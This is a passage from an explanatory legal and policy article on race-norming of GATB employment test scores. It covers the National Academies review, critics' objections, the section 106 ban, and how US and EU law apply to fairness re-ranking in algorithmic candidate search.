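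For one family of skilled jobs, Gottfredson reports that a raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 79th percentile, a Hispanic applicant at the 62nd and a white or Asian applicant at the 38th within their own groups. If all three applied for the same job, the office would refer the Black applicant first and the white or Asian applicant last, despite their equal raw scores. On a normal curve, these percentiles are 0.8 standard deviations above the group's average, 0.3 above and 0.3 below. The adjustment therefore removed the whole average gap between the groups.

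Applicants did not know that their scores were adjusted by group. Reason's *Civil Rights* (1991) describes a man in Virginia whose test handout said a score of 50 meant he had scored higher than 49% of test-takers nationwide.

In 1986 the Justice Department challenged the method as intentional racial discrimination. The National Academies' *Issues in Equity and Law* traces the dispute between the two departments to different ideas of equality. The Justice Department held that the law must ignore race whatever the motive, while supporters of preferences argued that ignoring race would preserve the effects of past discrimination. The Employment Service agreed not to extend the method until a committee of the National Academy of Sciences had reviewed it.

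### What the 1989 review found

The National Academies' *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* estimates an average correlation of 0.30 between GATB scores and supervisors' ratings of job performance, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.4 for about 90% of jobs. At that average correlation, someone at the 16th percentile on the test has a 38% chance of being an above-average worker, and someone at the 84th percentile has a 62% chance.

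The committee then calculated what would happen if an office referred 20% of majority applicants and 30% of all applicants belonged to a minority group. It tried two assumptions, because some studies suggested that the test predicted performance less well for Black workers and slightly overestimated it:

| Assumption | Ranking by | Minority applicants referred | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
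| Test predicts equally well for both groups | Raw score | 4% | 0.22 |
| | Percentile within group | 20% | 0.20 |
| Test predicts less well for the minority and overestimates it | Raw score | 3% | 0.23 |
| | Percentile within group | 18% | 0.18 |

The adjustment therefore raised minority referrals at least fivefold and lowered the correlation by about 10% or 20%, depending on the assumption. The expected gain from using a test is roughly proportional to this correlation. If scores are normally distributed, an employer who hires one applicant in three would lose about 0.02 standard deviations of job performance under the first assumption, and an employer who hires one in twenty would lose about 0.10 under the second. The committee called the loss trivial when employers had few applicants to choose from, but warned that it could be much larger when they had 10 or 20 for each job.

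It also found that one national conversion table did not suit every job. Across 72 jobs, the median gap between the groups' average scores was 0.85 standard deviations, but in half of the jobs the gap was below 0.65 or above 1.10. A fixed adjustment would overcorrect in some jobs and undercorrect in others, as fixed bonus points can.

### Which errors count as unfair

The committee's main argument for adjusting scores concerned prediction errors. It illustrated this with a study of 91 white and 45 Black carpenters, whom it divided into good and poor workers by their supervisors' ratings:

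| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
|---|---|---|
| Good workers who failed the test | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Poor workers who passed the test | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
| Poor workers among those who passed | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

Among carpenters who were good workers, Black carpenters were more than three times as likely as white carpenters to fail the test. Among those who passed, Black carpenters were nearly three times as likely to be poor workers. The first comparison makes the test look biased against Black carpenters, and the second makes it look biased in their favour. Both error rates can be equal across the groups only if the test predicts performance perfectly or the groups have the same joint distribution of scores and performance.

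The committee gave more weight to comparing the test scores of workers who perform equally well on the job, which is close to the modern goal of equal opportunity in ranking. It reasoned that a test that predicts performance weakly rejects many low scorers of every race who could do the job, and that these errors should not fall mainly on groups already harmed by discrimination.

It also described an adjustment based directly on this idea. Suppose the groups' average scores differ by m and the correlation between scores and performance is r. The test then predicts a performance gap of r × m, which in turn accounts for only r² × m of the gap in scores. Workers who perform equally well would still differ by the rest, so the adjustment adds

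(1 − r²) × m

to each minority score. With r at 0.3 and a gap of one standard deviation, it adds 0.91, almost as much as within-group percentiles do. With a perfect test, it adds nothing.

The committee recommended keeping some form of adjustment and telling employers and applicants how it worked. It also suggested studying a compromise in which an office refers everyone who qualifies by either ranking. In its example, an employer asks for four applicants. The office would refer three white applicants and one Black applicant by raw score, or one white applicant and three Black applicants by within-group percentile. The combined list has six people, so nobody loses a referral, but the white applicants face more competition for the job.

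### The critics' case

Gottfredson objects that the committee presented a political choice as a scientific finding. Under the committee's standard, every imperfect but unbiased test counts as unfair whenever groups have different average scores. She also argues that the remedy doesn't match the problem. Prediction errors affect low scorers of all races, but the adjustment raises every Black and Hispanic score and no others, and it mostly helps the higher scorers in those groups, because offices refer them first. For each person referred because of the adjustment, someone with a higher raw score is not referred.

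She reworked the carpenter data to show the drawback. If the Black carpenters' scores were raised until good workers in both groups passed at about the same rate, 14 good Black workers would pass instead of 8. But the number of poor Black workers who passed would rise from 5 to 17, and the share of Black carpenters the test classified correctly would fall from 71% to 58%. An employer who hired everyone who passed would find that more than half of the Black carpenters hired were poor workers, which could reinforce prejudice.

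This is a serious objection, though it rests on 45 people and on supervisors' ratings, which may be biased. The committee and Gottfredson largely agree on the arithmetic. They disagree on how bad it is to reject a good worker compared with hiring a poor one, and the data cannot settle that.

They also disagree about the size of the loss. Gottfredson argues that the committee's statistical corrections understated how well the test predicts performance, and a more predictive test would increase the loss from any adjustment. Later research has questioned corrections that raise such estimates. According to the research organisation HumRRO, a re-examination led by the psychologist Paul Sackett found that structured interviews, not cognitive ability tests, may be the best predictor of job performance.

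### The ban in section 106

The Department of Labor told state agencies and other grant recipients to stop adjusting GATB scores by race or ethnicity, but let them keep using the test. Congress went further in section 106 of the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which amended Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code (2011) as 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(l), applies to selecting or referring people for jobs or promotion. It forbids adjusting candidates' scores on "employment related tests", setting different pass marks, or acting to "otherwise alter the results" because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

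The ban applies even if an adjustment is small, well-intentioned or makes predictions more accurate. It covers most of the techniques compared in *Within-Group Norming and Other Forms of Score Adjustment in Preemployment Testing* (Sackett and Wilk, 1994), including within-group percentiles and bonus points. *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (Bent, 2020) describes how federal appeals courts have applied the ban. In 2001 one court wrote that adding ten points to each Black candidate's score, or equalising the groups' averages, would break the law. In 2006 another ruled against the city of Shreveport for separating exam scores by race and sex. Courts have been more lenient about physical fitness tests, and in 2016 one accepted a standard of 30 push-ups for men and 14 for women.

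Employers can still use banding, which treats scores as equal if the difference between them could be due to measurement error. The 2001 decision accepted banding in principle, as long as it was not a disguised way of raising one group's scores. But Gottfredson points out that bands can be very wide. On one common test, a band at the usual 95% confidence level spans 0.96 standard deviations, almost exactly the average gap between Black and white test-takers. She adds that banding largely removes the difference in selection rates only if the employer prefers minority candidates within the band, which brings back the legal problem.

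### Whether the ban covers candidate search

Suppose the scores of the six applicants came from an employer's programming test. Adding 0.029 to each woman's score produces the order ABABAB. DetGreedy produces the same order without changing any scores. The bonus clearly breaks section 106. DetGreedy probably does too, because "otherwise alter the results" is broad enough to include changing the order.

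The answer is less clear if the scores come from a ranker that reads profiles and past recruiter behaviour. Bent argues that section 106 does not apply to machine-learning systems of this kind:

- Congress wrote "employment related tests" here but used the broader term "employment practice" elsewhere in the same law. The Americans with Disabilities Act likewise mentions tests separately from "other selection criteria".
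- The debates in Congress concerned ability tests such as the GATB, and nobody discussed other ways of choosing between applicants.
- An employer with a valid affirmative action plan could set different minimum school grades by race without breaking section 106, because grades are not a test the employer gives. A model that predicts success from such information should be treated in the same way.

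The opposing argument is that the ranker, like the GATB programme, gives each candidate a number that predicts suitability and orders people by it. The statute covers referral as well as hiring. Congress left "employment related tests" undefined, so a court could decide that it makes no difference how the information was collected. The argument is stronger when the ranker uses answers to a questionnaire, a game or a recorded interview. The section 106 rulings that Bent discusses concern exams and fitness tests, so they do not settle how the ban applies to a service such as LinkedIn's recruiter search.

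Re-ranking could still be unlawful even if this argument succeeded. Another part of Title VII prohibits employment practices in which race or sex was a motivating factor, even if other factors also played a part. An operator whose rule ranks a man lower because he is a man would need a separate justification.

### US law and policy up to December 2026

The main justification comes from two Supreme Court decisions, United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979) and Johnson v. Transportation Agency (1987), which allowed voluntary affirmative action if the plan addressed a clear imbalance in the workforce, did not unnecessarily harm other workers and was temporary. Bent argues that a fairness constraint in an algorithm can meet these conditions because it does not exclude anyone. He thinks a strict rule of equal selection rates is the most likely to need an end date, so by his reasoning minimum counts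 are riskier than equal opportunity.

Ricci v. DeStefano (2009) narrowed employers' options. New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others. The Court ruled that this was racial discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Re-ranking candidates after their scores are known is closer to what New Haven did than designing a fairer test in advance is. *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back* (2022) uses banding as a legal model to argue that some bias-aware algorithms are still lawful.

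Later decisions have made race-conscious measures harder to defend. In 2023 the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard, but under different laws from the one that governs private employers. In Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services (2025), the Court held that members of majority groups do not have to meet a higher standard of proof in discrimination cases. In Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield (2026), a federal appeals court held that a preference for diversity is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision.

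Federal policy has moved further than the courts. An executive order of April 2025 targeted disparate-impact liability, which Tech Policy Press' *The Trump Administration's War on DEI Will Enable AI-Powered Job Discrimination* criticises as a misreading of the law. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the federal guidelines on employee selection and affirmative action unconstitutional in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*. The Office argues that unequal results should create liability only when they point to likely intentional discrimination, and that tests are presumed to be job-related. It also treats neutral measures as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, re-ranking to a racial target would be unlawful even if section 106 did not apply.

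The opinion states the executive branch's position and does not bind the courts. The Supreme Court has not overruled Weber or Johnson. Title VII's disparate-impact provision, which Congress added in the same 1991 Act that banned score adjustment, also remains in force, and workers can still sue under it.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, has been withdrawing its own rules and guidance:

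- It rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans, according to Law360's *EEOC Scraps Long-Standing Affirmative Action Guidance*.
- On July 21 it voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers state the race and sex of their workers, as Olson and Savage (2026) report in *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*.
- It sent the White House a proposal to rescind guidelines that help employers avoid unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.
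- In October it voted to withdraw guidance from 2012 on the use of criminal records, according to Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*.

Employers therefore face less federal pressure to even out results and more legal risk if they use race or sex to do so. Removing group data from a ranker avoids explicit group adjustments, but *Race-Aware Algorithms* warns that it does not prevent discriminatory effects and makes them harder to detect. A safer course is to use group labels only for measurement and distribute exposure without them, for instance through lotteries that reflect uncertainty about each candidate's merit. Even these methods could be challenged under the Justice Department's view if the operator adopted them to change the racial balance.

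### European Union

EU law also bans discrimination by race and sex at work, but it expressly permits some positive action. Article 157(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets member states give the under-represented sex specific advantages in working life, and Directive 2000/43 has a similar provision for racial and ethnic origin. Both provisions give this permission to member states, so whether a private company may take positive action on its own depends on national law.

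The EU's Court of Justice has limited preferences based on sex in public employment. In Kalanke (1995), it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men. In Marschall (1997), it accepted such a preference because the employer still had to consider reasons specific to an individual man. In Abrahamsson (2000), it rejected a rule that could place a sufficiently qualified candidate above a better qualified one.

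The most relevant case for re-ranking is Badeck (2000), in which the court accepted a German rule requiring interviews for at least as many qualified women as men, or for all the qualified women who applied. A minimum count for a shortlist is similar because it affects who gets considered and leaves the final choice open. But a platform that automatically hired the top-ranked person would be closer to the rules the court rejected.

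Data protection law adds another restriction. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits companies from processing special categories of data, which include racial and ethnic origin but not gender. Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, creates an exception for providers of high-risk systems, which include systems for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. These providers may process special-category data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and postponing the rules for high-risk ones.

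As adopted, the exception suits an audit or the training of a score correction better than continuous re-ranking. The Act limits it to checking the datasets used to build and test a system and requires the group data to be deleted afterwards, whereas DetGreedy needs every candidate's group for each search. The exception also covers only the use of data, so a provider that may lawfully use ethnicity to find a bias still needs a basis in equality law to move candidates up or down because of their ethnicity.
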